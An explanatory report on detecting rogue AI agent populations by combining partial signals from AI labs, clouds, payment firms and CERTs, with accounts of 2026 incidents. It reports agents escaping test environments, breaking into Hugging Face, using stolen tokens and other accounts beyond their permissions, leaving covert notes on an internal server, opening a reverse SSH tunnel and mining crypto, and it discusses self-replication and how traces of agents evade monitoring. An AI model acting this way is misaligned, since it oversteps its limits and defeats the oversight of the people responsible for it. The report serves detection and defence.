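# Combining partial signals of a rogue AI agent population across clouds, payment firms, AI labs and CERTs

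## Rogue agent populations and the institutions that might notice them

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that works towards a goal over many steps using tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. A *rogue agent population* is many running copies of one or more AI agents that act outside the control of any responsible person or organisation and can obtain resources to keep running. An agent that misbehaves in a company's test system but stops when the company shuts that system down does not qualify, because it cannot keep itself running. A criminal's botnet (a network of hijacked devices under one operator's command) does not qualify either, even if it relies heavily on AI, because the operator controls it.

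A rogue agent population would be an extreme form of what researchers call loss of control. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) starts from the definition in the International AI Safety Report, which covers systems that "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, proposes seven warning signs, of which the unauthorised acquisition of resources is the closest to this report's subject. The press uses "rogue" more loosely, for almost any agent that oversteps its task, and by that usage there were many rogue agents in 2026. As far as public reporting shows, nobody had confirmed a self-sustaining population by the end of November 2026. Claims about how one would behave rest on laboratory tests and on analogy with smaller incidents.

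### What a population would need

Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, built RepliBench, a set of tests of whether models can replicate on their own. They divide the job into obtaining resources, copying out the model's weights (the file of learned numbers that makes up the model), installing copies on new machines, and staying on those machines for long periods. For spotting a population from outside, a more useful list is the five things it would have to get from other people: compute, a model, money, accounts and network connections.

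Every copy of an agent has to run on a computer, which the agents can either rent or break into. If they use a commercial model through its API (the interface programs use to send it requests), the software that directs them can run on an ordinary laptop, but every step of reasoning passes through the provider's servers, where the provider may be able to detect it. Agents that run their own copy of a model's weights, whether stolen or openly published, need much more hardware, but the model's developer can't see what they are doing.

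The first two needs create a need for money. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent could produce five million tokens (short pieces of text) a day, at a cost of about $75. A thousand such agents would cost about $75,000 a day, which is a lot to earn or steal without attracting attention. The researchers add that the agents need not pay if they can exploit weaknesses in other people's systems. Renting, paying and sending email all require accounts, most of which involve some identity check. The agents also need network connections to reach the model, communicate with each other and find new machines.

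How these needs combine would depend on the form the population took, which nobody knows. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes researchers at the AI company Anthropic, who describe a slow "digital slime mold" on poorly secured devices, a capable hacking model that breaches data centres quickly, and a model that cheats people out of compute credits. A population running on hijacked television boxes would rent nothing and pay nobody, so cloud providers and payment firms might have no record of it. The traces would be with device owners, internet providers and whoever handles their complaints. The model that cheats people would instead show up in disputed payments and odd cloud accounts, perhaps without any break-ins.

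### Four institutions and their reporting lines

Cloud providers rent out computing power, often by the hour. Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure are the best known, and there are many smaller ones. Outsiders send complaints about a customer's behaviour to the provider's abuse desk, which resolves most of them by warning or suspending the customer. Serious crime goes to the police, and in the European Union a provider must also report significant incidents in its own service to a national authority or response team.

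Payment firms (banks, card issuers, payment processors, cryptocurrency exchanges) move money and check who is moving it. In most countries they must report possibly criminal conduct to a financial intelligence unit, the government office that collects these "suspicious activity reports". American police forces also use the term "suspicious activity report" for a different document, which they send to fusion centers.

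AI labs develop models, sell access to them and log how customers use them. When they find abuse, they usually close the account and sometimes publish a report on the case. Formal reporting duties are recent. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services, and EU law requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

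A CERT, or computer emergency response team (also called a CSIRT), handles reports of cyber incidents for a country or a single organisation. It depends largely on what victims choose or are required to tell it. A national CERT warns other possible victims, informs its government and exchanges information with its counterparts abroad.

The institutions that might notice a rogue agent population mostly report to different recipients. A cloud provider's abuse desk writes to its customer, a bank reports to the financial intelligence unit, an AI lab answers to an AI regulator, and a hacked hospital calls the CERT. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners in security, open-source investigation and AI safety, and found that no single institution combines network, financial and institutional evidence to watch for AI loss of control.

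### Four records with one possible cause

An invented case illustrates the difficulty. On Monday a new customer rents a server with eight GPUs (the chips that run AI models) from a mid-sized cloud company and runs it at full capacity day and night. The company's staff assume the customer is a start-up with a deadline. On Tuesday a payment firm sees someone use a prepaid card to make small hosting payments to several merchants, as many freelance web developers do. On Wednesday the owner of a discussion forum complains to an AI lab that somebody is using the lab's model to register dozens of accounts. The lab gets many such complaints, and marketing firms cause most of them. On Friday a hospital sends its national CERT a log showing forty minutes of failed logins from one internet address. Machines on the open internet attract probes like this every day.

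Each of these records is a *fragment*, meaning one institution's partial observation of a possible rogue population. A fragment usually has an innocent explanation on its own. But all four could come from one group of agents, copies of an openly published model that run on the rented server, pay for it with the prepaid card, use the lab account for help with harder problems, and probe the hospital for more machines to run on. It is still more likely that the records come from four unrelated people, and nobody could tell which explanation is right from a single file.

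*Fusion* means combining partial signals from several institutions into one assessment of what is happening. It has five steps: notice, link, weigh, pass on and act. If one step fails, little information is available for the later ones.

Noticing means that a person or an automated rule flags the record as odd and keeps it. In the hypothetical case, most staff would not do this. The experts Bollinger and colleagues interviewed thought a rogue agent's use of compute would be hard to distinguish from the enormous amount of legitimate automated traffic.

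*Linkage* means establishing that records held by different institutions concern the same actor or group. It usually relies on an *indicator*, a shareable detail that may reveal an actor, such as an IP address, the digital fingerprint of a file (a file hash), a wallet address or a pattern of behaviour. The address in the hospital's log belongs to the cloud company, whose billing records contain the card number, and the lab's login records show the same address. The links therefore exist, but the CERT cannot see the billing records, and the cloud company has no reason to open them until somebody asks about that address.

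Analysts must still weigh the records they have linked. The *likelihood ratio* of a signal is how many times more probable the signal is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If round-the-clock use of a new server is three times as probable from a rogue population as from an ordinary customer, the ratio is 3. The odds that a rental belongs to a rogue population also depend on the *base rate*, meaning how common the thing sought is before any signal is considered. If one new rental in a million belonged to a rogue population, the signal would raise the odds to about three in a million. Analysts must also watch for *circular reporting*, in which one observation arrives through several channels and is mistaken for independent confirmation. For example, the hospital might complain to both the cloud company and the CERT. If the cloud company then alerts the lab and the lab alerts the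 CERT, the CERT has two reports of the same probe.

Passing on means getting the assessment, or the fragments of evidence behind it, to someone with the authority to use it. Two kinds of organization exist largely to do this, though neither developed around AI agents. An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) is a member organization through which firms in one sector exchange threat information. A fusion center is a government office, usually run by a state or city in the United States, where several agencies pool and analyse threat reports.

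The power to act is also split among institutions. The cloud company can suspend the server, the payment firm can block the card, the lab can close the account and the hospital can shut off the login page. If only the cloud company acts, any copies already running elsewhere will continue. The *fusion delay* is the time from the first recorded fragment to a joint assessment that someone can act on. In the invented case, the delay starts on Monday with the server rental, four days before the hospital sees anything.

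A year before the incidents of 2026, Somani, Friedman and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research institute, published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025). They reported that governments and developers shared no common framework for analysing the risk and did not agree on its best warning signs, which hampered early detection. Detection relied on tests before a model's release and on developers' own monitoring, with limited independent checking. Companies' published safety frameworks set no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. The RAND team urged governments to improve information sharing among everyone involved, including the tracking of compute, and to consider making incident reports mandatory. They were worried about delay because containment may not work once a system has gained control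 of significant resources.

### What the incidents of 2026 did and did not involve

The rogue agent incidents that made the news began with agents that labs or evaluators had launched. The best known is the attack of July 2026, in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

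In tests by AISI, which deliberately gave the models internet access, one agent invented several identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into an open-source project. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, from early August, points out that every incident reported by then came from tests of hacking ability and that only the Hugging Face case involved a breakout. It also notes that the unwanted behaviour took at least several days to detect, and sometimes months.

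In September, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) reported researchers' findings that OpenAI's agents had reached at least 12 more websites. In October, outside researchers described a "fleet" of agents on the cloud platform of the Chinese company Tencent. While trying to find out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most visitors use, the agents probed a map service's protected systems. According to a Bloomberg columnist in Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots*, Tencent confirmed that the activity came from evaluations of other companies' models.

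In each of these cases, a known organisation started the agents through its own tests or evaluations. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell nonetheless sees "significant loss of control events" in them, because OpenAI's agents also took over part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. He has a point about control, but temporarily losing control of agents is less serious than having a population of agents that supports itself and has no owner.

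One criminal campaign comes closer to a rogue agent population in how it was funded. The security company Symantec set up a decoy AI system and caught an agent whose instructions allowed it up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The agent searched for exposed AI systems to hijack, and its operators mined cryptocurrency at the victims' expense. Symantec, quoted in TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, judged that the design was meant to sustain itself, with each break-in able to pay for the next. The agent still had human operators, who wrote its instructions and meant to profit.

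AI models have so far replicated in tests. In the Anthropic study *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), Zhou and Freeman found that a model with 9 billion parameters (the learned numbers in its weights) could get a model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tested. Models of up to 30 billion parameters completed many individual steps of replication but made mistakes when they had to carry them out in sequence. GLM-5.2, an openly published model, completed the whole sequence, though in simplified tests with some security measures removed. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) adds that the experiments showed no replication through commercial data centres. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past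 rate.

Ciaran Martin, who once led Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the study, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Other specialists, in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, had objected that a modern model runs to hundreds of gigabytes and that moving it through a monitored company network would produce conspicuous traffic. That objection is strong for the largest models but much weaker for a 9-billion-parameter model, which takes up about 4.5 gigabytes at four bits per parameter. It is weaker still where nobody monitors the network, as in most homes.

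Sourbut (2026), a co-author of RepliBench, wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* on 9 October that AI agents had already broken into and out of systems, but that full escape remained hypothetical. On 30 November, Miner (2026) sorted the year's "escaped AI" headlines into four categories in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, a personal blog post and therefore a weak source. The categories were a containment failure, a misconfigured evaluation, a flaw in how a coding tool trusted its host machine, and a controlled study. They likewise included no self-sustaining population.

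How reassuring this is depends on who has been looking. The group that exposed the Tencent agents calls itself Swarmchasers, and most of its members met at a hackathon in San Francisco. They believe there are "more undiscovered fleets all over the internet". That is a guess, and a fleet of misdirected test agents would fall well short of a population that keeps itself running. A large population would probably have left traces that somebody recognised by now, but a small one could go unrecognised, appearing in several institutions' records as a busy server, a prepaid card and a few failed logins.

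## What clouds, payment firms, AI labs and CERTs can each see

Any signs of a rogue AI population that these institutions notice will be a by-product of work they do for other reasons. An AI lab logs requests so it can bill for them and catch abuse, a cloud company measures what its customers rent, a bank looks for fraud, and a hospital keeps login records for its security staff.

### AI labs

A lab that sells access to a model holds the most revealing record, the text that agents send and receive. Each time an agent calls the model, the lab receives the agent's instructions and the results of its last action, and sends back the model's reply. The lab also has the account name, payment method, internet address and time. A rogue population might appear as a group of accounts whose agents share instructions, pass notes to each other or keep asking how to find cheap servers.

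Nobody can read all this by hand, so much of the checking has to be automated. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes three layers of automated checks. Fast filters screen requests and replies as they happen, slower classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) re-examine whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs look for problems that the live checks missed. These checks generate many alerts that staff must sort, and they still miss a lot. The paper cites an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. Those incidents were faults in running services, so the figure can't be applied directly to rogue agents, but agents that try to look like customers should be harder to catch automatically than a broken service.

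The most common innocent explanation is ordinary automation. Software companies run agents all day, open separate accounts for separate projects and send almost identical instructions thousands of times. A thousand very active agents spread over a hundred accounts would cost about $750 a day per account, which a busy software firm could plausibly spend.

A lab's view has several gaps. Bollinger and colleagues note that some providers let business customers turn off all logging of inputs and outputs, and that anyone can currently buy access to commercial models under a pseudonym. The lab also sees only what passes through its own service. It loses track of agents that switch to a competitor's model, and it cannot inspect the machines that store the agents' files and run their programs.

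The largest gap is openly published weights, which anyone can run without the developer seeing. Bollinger and colleagues cite a study of 8,608 collections of models on Hugging Face whose safety training had been weakened, with 43.1 million recorded downloads. The modified models complied with 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for the originals.

### Clouds and GPU rental firms

Cloud companies know who signed up, how they pay, which machines they launched and how heavily they use them. Most can also keep *network flow records*, which list the addresses a machine exchanged data with, when, and how much, but not what the data contained. A population renting its own servers might show up as a series of new accounts that launch the same type of machine with the same software and then communicate with each other. If it had hijacked a customer's account, the sign would be GPUs that the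 customer's staff never ordered. A cybersecurity director whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed thought spikes in GPU use and unauthorised launches would be the most visible signals from agents that host their own model.

How visible a rental is depends on the size of the model. The same director put the minimum for a model of frontier ability at eight to sixteen GPUs, or seventy-two or more for "mixture of experts" designs, which divide a model into specialised parts. A rental that size stands out at a small provider. A 9-billion-parameter model of the kind Zhou and Freeman tested fits on a single ordinary graphics card and would not stand out at any provider.

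Even a large compute rental usually has an ordinary explanation, such as a start-up training a model or a film studio rendering scenes. The cloud provider normally cannot tell what the rental is for, because it does not look inside its customers' workloads, and many customers would leave if it did.

*Let It Flow* (2025), the technical paper on the AI agent ROME, describes how such a signal looked to the team that received it. The team, affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, trained ROME with reinforcement learning, a method in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The agent worked in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it could run commands. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the company's internal network and traffic that resembled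 cryptocurrency mining. The team assumed the cause was a conventional security problem, either a badly configured rule for outgoing traffic or an outside intruder.

The violations then recurred across several training runs, with no clear pattern in time. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with its own training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent used tools and ran code. The model's logs showed the agent issuing the commands. In the most striking instance, it had opened a *reverse SSH tunnel*, a connection from inside the system to an outside address that lets someone outside get back in past the filters on incoming traffic. It had also diverted GPUs from training to mining. None of its tasks included instructions to open a tunnel or to mine.

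The match between the two sets of records is good evidence that the agent's commands caused the traffic. It is weaker evidence for the team's explanation that the behaviour arose as a side effect of reinforcement learning. Some press coverage went further than the team's claims. The paper does not support Axios' headline, *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), because the team describes a tunnel and misused computing time but no copy of the model running anywhere else.

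Alibaba's researchers also had advantages that investigators of a rogue population would lack. They could read both the firewall alerts and the agent's own logs without asking another institution. If agents were running on a rented server, the cloud company would have the network records, but any log of the agents' commands would be on a machine that the agents controlled. Mining on a training server also broke the firewall's rules, whereas a customer who mines on a rented server may be breaking only the provider's terms of service. The team's account gives no dates, so it is unclear how long the wrong explanation lasted.

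### Payment firms and crypto exchanges

A payment firm records who holds an account, which merchant received the money, how much, and when. It usually has the best evidence of a customer's identity. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contrasts banks, which must verify their customers under "know-your-customer" rules, with online services that can trace an action only to a pseudonymous user. When an agent uses somebody's bank account, its actions can by default be attributed to that person.

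This helps only if the person is really behind the agent. If an agent pays with a stolen or borrowed identity, an investigator would trace it to a real person who may know nothing about it. Chan and colleagues also warn of *Sybil attacks*, in which one actor creates many false identities. To a payment firm, a rogue population using such identities might look like unrelated customers making small payments to hosting companies, perhaps from the same device. Cardholders might also complain about server rentals they never made, though such complaints usually result from ordinary card theft.

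Cryptocurrency changes which records exist. Axios describes it as a pathway into the economy for AI agents, which could use it to exchange funds and set up businesses. Exchanges generally check a customer's identity when converting coins to ordinary money. Most blockchains, the shared ledgers that record transfers between wallets, are public but identify the parties only by wallet address. Bollinger and colleagues list wallet activity that does not fit human patterns as a possible sign of a rogue agent, but automated trading programs already produce such activity. A specialist in satellite and mapping evidence, interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues, also cautioned that analysts may overestimate how much they can learn about any particular agent from blockchain records.

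Payment firms can't see what kind of computing a payment bought. A card statement might show $2,000 paid to a cloud company, which could cover a month of website hosting or a weekend of GPUs. If a host accepts cryptocurrency directly, no bank or exchange sees the purchase. Bollinger and colleagues found little published research on how agents handle money and call for dedicated work on it. The payment patterns here are therefore inferred from ordinary fraud, and nobody has observed them in a rogue population.

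### CERTs and the victims who report to them

A victim of a break-in may find failed logins, unfamiliar accounts, malicious files or an unexplained electricity or cloud bill. A CERT hears from many victims, so it may notice the same address or piece of software at a hospital, a school and a shipping company in the same week.

The specialists whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed suggested several ways an autonomous intruder might differ from a human one. A spreading agent might look like a swarm of bots. It might do far more than the job required, such as disguising an entire program where a human would disguise one function and rename a few variables. It might use the skills of a state intelligence service against a trivial target. Human criminals often buy stolen passwords on underground markets, but an agent that did every step itself would leave no record of such a purchase. One interviewee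 expected a rogue agent to repair the security hole it entered through, to lock out later intruders. Human criminals have also patched machines to keep rivals out, although the paper says this behaviour has no direct human analogue.

These are reasonable guesses, but a CERT would have trouble using them. The most common explanation for probes and break-ins is routine scanning or human criminals with automated tools, and the technical evidence seldom shows who or what is operating the tools. One interviewee, a cybersecurity practitioner, added that security teams do not currently record whether an attack involved AI, because knowing this does not help them stop it. A CERT searching last year's reports for autonomous intruders would therefore find few that record whether AI was involved.

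For agents that run entirely on private hardware, reports from the people and organisations they deal with may be the only outside record of their activity. Public AI incident databases accept such reports, but Bollinger and colleagues found no arrangement that commits a government or the industry to investigate them.

### Registrars, code hosts and forum operators

Registrars sell internet domain names and keep useful records of buyers' contact and payment details. A machine learning engineer interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues suggested that agents may leave statistical fingerprints when they set up websites and servers, such as a preference for certain domain names, the same default cloud provider each time, or misplaced emojis in a server's health checks. These habits could connect sites that otherwise look unrelated, though the emojis are a single anecdote.

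Code hosts such as GitHub see new accounts, code changes and accidentally published passwords. Bollinger and colleagues give the example of a 56-hour burst of code changes. As more developers leave coding assistants running overnight, such bursts will be weaker evidence of a rogue agent. One interviewee said that developers increasingly keep AI-modified code to themselves when they do not trust its quality, so code hosts may also see less of the relevant work in future.

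Forum operators see registrations and posts. Many near-identical messages or several posts within one millisecond would suggest automation, but most such automation is spam.

| Institution | What a rogue population might look like | Commonest ordinary explanation | What the institution cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI lab | Several accounts with the same instructions, heavy API use, requests about obtaining servers | A software firm running its own agents | Models run elsewhere, competitors' services, the customer's machines |
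| Cloud or GPU rental firm | Matching sign-ups, repeated launches, GPUs busy day and night, traffic between new accounts | A start-up or research group with a large job | Usually the content of the workload |
| Payment firm or crypto exchange | Small payments to many hosts, one device behind several customers, disputed server rentals | Freelance developers, card theft, trading programs | What computing the money bought; anything the agents took by hacking |
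| CERT or victim | Failed logins, hijacked machines, unusually thorough intrusions | Routine scanning or human criminals | The operator, and break-ins that nobody reports |
| Registrar | Batches of similar domain names | Marketing firms and domain speculators | What runs behind the website |
| Code host | Long bursts of changes, new accounts, leaked keys | Coding assistants with a human owner | Private code and where it runs |
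| Forum operator | Bulk registrations, near-identical posts | Spam | The machine and the model behind the posts |

### How the set-up changes what outsiders can see

Whether an institution can see any sign of the agents depends on where the agents do their reasoning and where they act. Bollinger and colleagues distinguish four arrangements, which can overlap.

In a *cloud-hosted enterprise* arrangement, an organisation runs agents for its own use in a cloud environment it manages, and usually pays a lab for the model. The lab logs each reasoning step unless the customer has opted out, and the organisation's monitoring software logs each action. Outsiders see almost none of these records unless somebody leaves a dashboard or log file exposed.

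An agent can also be built into commercial software that a vendor runs for its customers over the internet. The paper calls such agents *SaaS-embedded* (SaaS stands for software as a service). The same agent may serve hundreds of client organisations. Each client gets a filtered report on its own use, so only the vendor can see that the agent has behaved strangely at twenty clients at once. Outsiders can do little more than study the vendor's security before they buy.

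With *hybrid execution*, the agent's files and tools are on a machine that its user controls, while a commercial model does the reasoning. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code works this way. The local machine has a record of what the agent did, and the lab has a record of what it asked the model. Someone watching the network can also see a connection to one of the lab's known internet addresses at every reasoning step.

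*Fully local* agents run an openly published model on their operator's own hardware. They have no lab account or model bill, and they don't connect to an inference provider (a company that runs models for others). On the web, they look much like a person using a browser. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that these agents leave almost no outside traces.

A rogue population would most likely take the hybrid or the fully local form, because the other two normally have an organisation that pays the bills and could read the logs. It could hide inside such an organisation for a while, but the organisation that had failed to notice it would then hold the best evidence.

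Bollinger and colleagues' main proposal is to watch for traffic to the addresses of the companies that run the strongest models, which follows from the hybrid arrangement. These models need so many GPUs that a few companies run most of them, and an agent that relies on such a model has to keep contacting one of those companies. The cybersecurity director calls this monitoring "the single most reliable detection strategy available today".

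The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it has two weaknesses. So much legitimate software now contacts these addresses that, as the paper concedes, the traffic means little unless its scale or timing is unusual. The paper's summary also presents the method as needing no privileged access, but a machine's owner, hosting company and internet provider are best placed to see its connections.

The proposal also assumes that a dangerous agent needs a frontier model. Several interviewees agreed. One software engineer called the models that run on consumer hardware costing under $5,000 "really not that smart", and expected rising memory prices to push more computing towards the big providers. GLM-5.2's success in Zhou and Freeman's replication tests casts some doubt on this assumption. A population that only needs to be able to copy itself and find more machines could operate without the frontier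 companies, and monitoring their traffic would not detect it.

### Twelve traces, rated by judgement

Bollinger and colleagues list 12 observable traces of AI systems outside human control and rate each for feasibility (how practical it would be to monitor) and detection value. Two score high on both: conversations in which users report manipulative or disobedient behaviour, and work that is far more thorough or skilled than its purpose requires. Traffic to inference providers and plausible explanations that conceal what a system is really doing both have high value and medium feasibility. Unexpected outside connections, or copies appearing on new infrastructure, also have high value, but low feasibility unless regulators secure access to the data.

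The other seven are less valuable. Procurement records and regulatory filings, public code repositories, and AI incident databases are easy to monitor and have medium value. The paper gives medium ratings for both feasibility and value to vendors' security records, the statistical fingerprints of agent-built infrastructure, and oddities in how a system makes decisions. Continuous activity at an inhuman pace has medium feasibility and the lowest value of all.

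This ranking covers every kind of loss of control, including authorised systems that drift from their purpose, and would look different if it covered only rogue populations. The reported conversations score well partly because someone has already collected them at scale. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, examined over 183,000 publicly shared transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026 and identified 698 credible incidents related to scheming. Those transcripts came from people using AI products, whereas a population under nobody's control has no user to publish its conversations. Replication across new infrastructure is the trace that best fits such a population, but outsiders are less able to monitor it than any other trace.

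The ratings are expert judgement, and nobody has tested them. They draw on published literature and the 14 interviews, which the researchers agreed not to attribute to individuals. Four of the interviews informed the chapter on infrastructure and three the chapter on behaviour. The researchers say they could not check their framework against real cases because nobody has confirmed any. The ratings are also rough. Timing patterns have medium feasibility in one of the paper's tables and low feasibility in another.

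All three experts who discussed behaviour doubted that the timing of an agent's activity would give it away. One recalled that attackers learned long ago to add random delays to their programs, after defenders began looking for suspiciously regular activity. Another expected a rogue AI to operate during office hours. The third thought an agent with no deadline might have nothing to disguise, since it could split its work into steps that happen to run at a human pace. Timing might still expose a crude or careless agent. The Alibaba episode supports the experts' doubts in one respect, because the violations followed no clear schedule. The timestamps were useful only because the team could compare them with a second set of records.

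The interviewees agreed less on whether automated systems could detect a new kind of intruder. An AI safety researcher favoured *anomaly detection*, in which software learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it, as the best available way to find threats that nobody has seen before. A security engineer who had worked on such systems said "we never really succeeded at that". In his field, hand-written descriptions of known attacks had worked better. That approach is difficult to apply to rogue populations because there is no confirmed example to describe.

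### Seven warning signs and five levels

A February 2026 report by the Institute for Security and Technology starts from the behaviour of AI systems rather than from institutional records. It uses a method that American intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War, when they listed what an enemy would probably do before an attack and then watched for those actions. The report uses "indicator" for a type of behaviour to watch for, not for a shareable detail such as an internet address. It calls documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred an "indication".

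The seven behaviours are:

- scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of the system's operators;
- manipulation of vulnerable users, operators or other AI systems;
- deception, by false statements or by leaving out important facts;
- self-preservation, such as resisting shutdown or replacement;
- unauthorised acquisition of resources;
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system has learned a goal that worked in training but causes failure or harm in new situations;
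- drift, a gradual loss of safe behaviour after deployment.

Most of these are visible mainly to the lab that trained the model or the organisation that uses it, because detecting them requires knowing what the system was supposed to do. The exception is unauthorised acquisition of resources, which, according to the report, would likely show up as anomalous API calls, unexpected network connections, unusual requests for permissions, or attempts to copy data out. Some of that activity would pass through clouds and labs that had never dealt with the agents before. ROME's mining and its tunnel closely fit this description.

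The report sets out five levels of warning above Level 0, which is normal operation. At Level 1, the behaviours appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in systems that people use, or several studies pointing to the same behaviour. Level 3 covers repeated incidents with a consistent pattern across different deployments, or two or more of the behaviours in one system. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, three or more behaviours in a single case, strategic concealment, or measurable harm. At Level 5, controls have failed, corrective measures do not work, and harm is occurring on a large scale.

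The report does not say which level applied when it was published, and its levels describe AI systems in general, not a particular group of agents. The levels are also hard for a single institution to apply. ROME's behaviour alone would be Level 1, because it occurred during training. If a cloud company found the same mining and tunnelling on a paying customer's servers, it might reasonably call that an isolated incident, which is Level 2. The company could not tell from its own records whether the incident was part of a Level 3 pattern, because that would depend on what other cloud companies had found.

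## How the pieces came together after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case so far in which several organisations each held part of the evidence about one group of AI agents. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find software weaknesses and write working attacks on them. Some of the agents left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems, the servers behind its public site. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, Hugging Face had the traces of a break-in, and other companies hosted the accounts and machines that the agents used. For about nine days after the break-in began, nobody knew that these records were connected. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI and Hugging Face, which both had reputations to protect, and some of the rest comes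 from a short outside investigation.

### OpenAI's warning signs from May to early July

The technical report that OpenAI later published traces the behaviour to May, when an agent in a training run left a note on an internal package server asking for a file that was missing from its task. OpenAI had set up the server so that agents could fetch software. Other agents found the note, added their own requests, and over time turned the server into a message board. On 26 May some agents reached the internet and found six Hugging Face user tokens (strings of characters that work like passwords) that people had left exposed online. They used these tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face. At about that time, a team at OpenAI noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board.

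OpenAI found no evidence that the 26 May repository was connected to the July attack. Hugging Face presumably also had a record of the repository, but creating repositories is normal use of the site.

On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. The staff who investigated worked out much of what was happening. They tied the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

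The agents' activity then grew until the server failed late on 4 July. Responders investigating the failure found an unauthorised user account and other signs that agents had gained administrator control. They took the server offline, rebuilt it with new restrictions, and on 6 July reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. JFrog may have seen this as an ordinary bug report. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

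According to OpenAI's report, the leaders in charge of incident detection and response did not yet know about the message board or its significance, although the June responders had already identified it. The information had not passed between teams in the same company, where no privacy law or commercial rivalry prevented them from sharing it. OpenAI concedes that some of these early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It has since introduced automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning, which it claims would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but nobody outside the company has tested it.

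*Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, cites unnamed sources who said that an agent had left notes explaining how others could escape OpenAI's constraints, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify any.

### Traces at other companies, 8 to 13 July

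Soon after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents in the new round of tests reached a public website. Later that day they set up another message board on the rebuilt server.

From 9 July, evidence existed outside OpenAI. The agents took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the internet, and used it as a base for the rest of the campaign. The same day, they found leaked login details for a user's account at a storage service that OpenAI's report calls Organization 1. They kept files, credentials and attack tools in that account until 13 July. The agents did not break into Modal's own platform, a point Hugging Face added to its account of the attack after publication (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

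In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had broken into four accounts on four outside services as part of the attack. They used one account as a relay and staging post, stored data in another, and only read from the other two. They also used public paste sites, screenshot services and similar web tools, which required no break-in.

These services probably held only unremarkable records of things like a busy container, a login with valid details or a few odd uploads. An investigator at any one of them would have had little reason to connect those records to an AI lab. OpenAI's report describes how the company's own investigators found the accounts afterwards, and it does not credit any of the services with raising an alarm.

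The agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. That afternoon they ran their own commands there, and in under 13 hours they went from one compromised server process to administrator-level access in several clusters (groups of servers managed together). noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives Hugging Face's count of the actions it could reconstruct: 3,779 on 9 July, 1,135 on the 10th, 7,677 (about 44% of the total) on the 11th, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend cover had been weak.

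### What Hugging Face could work out alone

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion when its software for sorting security alerts, which uses a language model, linked several of them. By 16 July it had closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines and told law enforcement. That day it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the best record of what it knew before OpenAI helped.

Hugging Face's staff were right about much of the attack. They recognised that autonomous agents had carried out the whole attack through a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, and they thought the software directing the agents resembled a tool for security research. They could not tell which model was involved, but they considered a commercial model with its safeguards defeated and an openly published model without restrictions. The attackers were in fact OpenAI's test agents, most of them running on a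 model the company had never released.

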